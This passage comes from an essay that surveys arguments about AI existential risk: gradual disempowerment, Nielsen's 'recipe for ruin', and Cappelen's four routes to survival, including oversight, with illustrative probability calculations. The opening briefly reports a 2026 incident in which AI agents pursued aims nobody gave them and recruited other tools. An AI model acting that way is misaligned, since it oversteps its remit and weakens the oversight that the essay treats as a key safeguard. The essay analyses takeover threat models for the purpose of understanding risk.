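The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Better isolation and monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have stopped the July attack. But they expect people to test systems carefully before giving them more freedom, and this failure happened during testing and reached another company. An ordinary tool also doesn't recruit other tools when it malfunctions. Their view of AI as an ordinary tool still describes how most people use it today, but it will be harder to defend if agents keep pursuing aims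 that nobody gave them.

### Losing control without a rival

Humans might also lose control without a conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI filled these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and often give them less say in government.

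People could lose their importance without having an enemy, as horses did when tractors replaced them. Competition could cause this even if every AI system did as its owner asked. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to one that didn't. As the companies with the most AI grew richer, they could use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

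The main reason for doubt is that people would have time to respond. They could tax AI companies, distribute ownership of those companies or reserve some decisions for humans, and voters would have an obvious interest in doing so. But they would have to act before they had lost much of their influence, and there might be no single event to signal when. Business Standard reports that AI companies already disagree about how much authority people should eventually delegate to AI.

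A sudden catastrophe might also happen without a rival side. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, whether humans or machines used it. He worries there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy to make. One possible example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them, and researchers who had worked towards them have publicly stopped. If such recipes exist, superintelligent AI could find them much sooner than people would.

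A person could supply the aim and the strategy, while AI supplied the technical skill. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that can plan and understand power, but a person using a less independent system might be dangerous earlier. Such people would be easier to catch in some ways, because they would have to communicate, buy equipment and direct the work themselves.

Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to dismiss existential risk from AI because a machine takeover seems implausible. He also argues that alignment research can be counterproductive, since it makes powerful AI easier to sell without making the world less vulnerable to what AI discovers. His argument depends on there being a recipe for ruin, and he accepts that nobody yet knows of one. It is also about superintelligence, so it applies less directly to human-level systems.

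### Where a takeover could fail

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive, each of which would be enough by itself.

| Reason for survival | What would have to happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Researchers never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | Progress is fast, and millions of human-level systems might be enough |
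| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such AI | Each company and country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity | They may compete with people for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

Alignment in this sense does not require AI systems to care about people. Systems interested only in mathematics might leave humanity alone, but developers would have a reason to replace them with more useful ones.

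Oversight is difficult partly because it would have to keep working over the several thousand years of survival that the paper considers. If safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, and people never lowered that risk, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be about 63%.

Destruction happens only if all four fail. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed, then

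P(destruction) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

As an illustration, if each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the risk that all of them fail is 6.25%. The risk rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance of working and falls to 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. One failure may make another more likely, since a company that was careless about its systems' goals might also be careless about monitoring them. If this raised the chance that oversight fails to 90% and the other three stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 11%.

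The paper's definition of destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives. Permanent rule of that kind would still be disempowerment in the sense used here, so its probability would have to be added to that of destruction.

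The paper gives four ways humanity could survive, and treats a lasting conflict between hostile AI systems as a special case of one of them, oversight. Such a conflict can also count as a fifth way. If hostile systems had a 50% chance of failing to unite, and every route to destruction required them to unite, a risk of 6.25% would fall to about 3%. The reduction would be smaller if a single system, or a person with its help, could do enough damage without the others.
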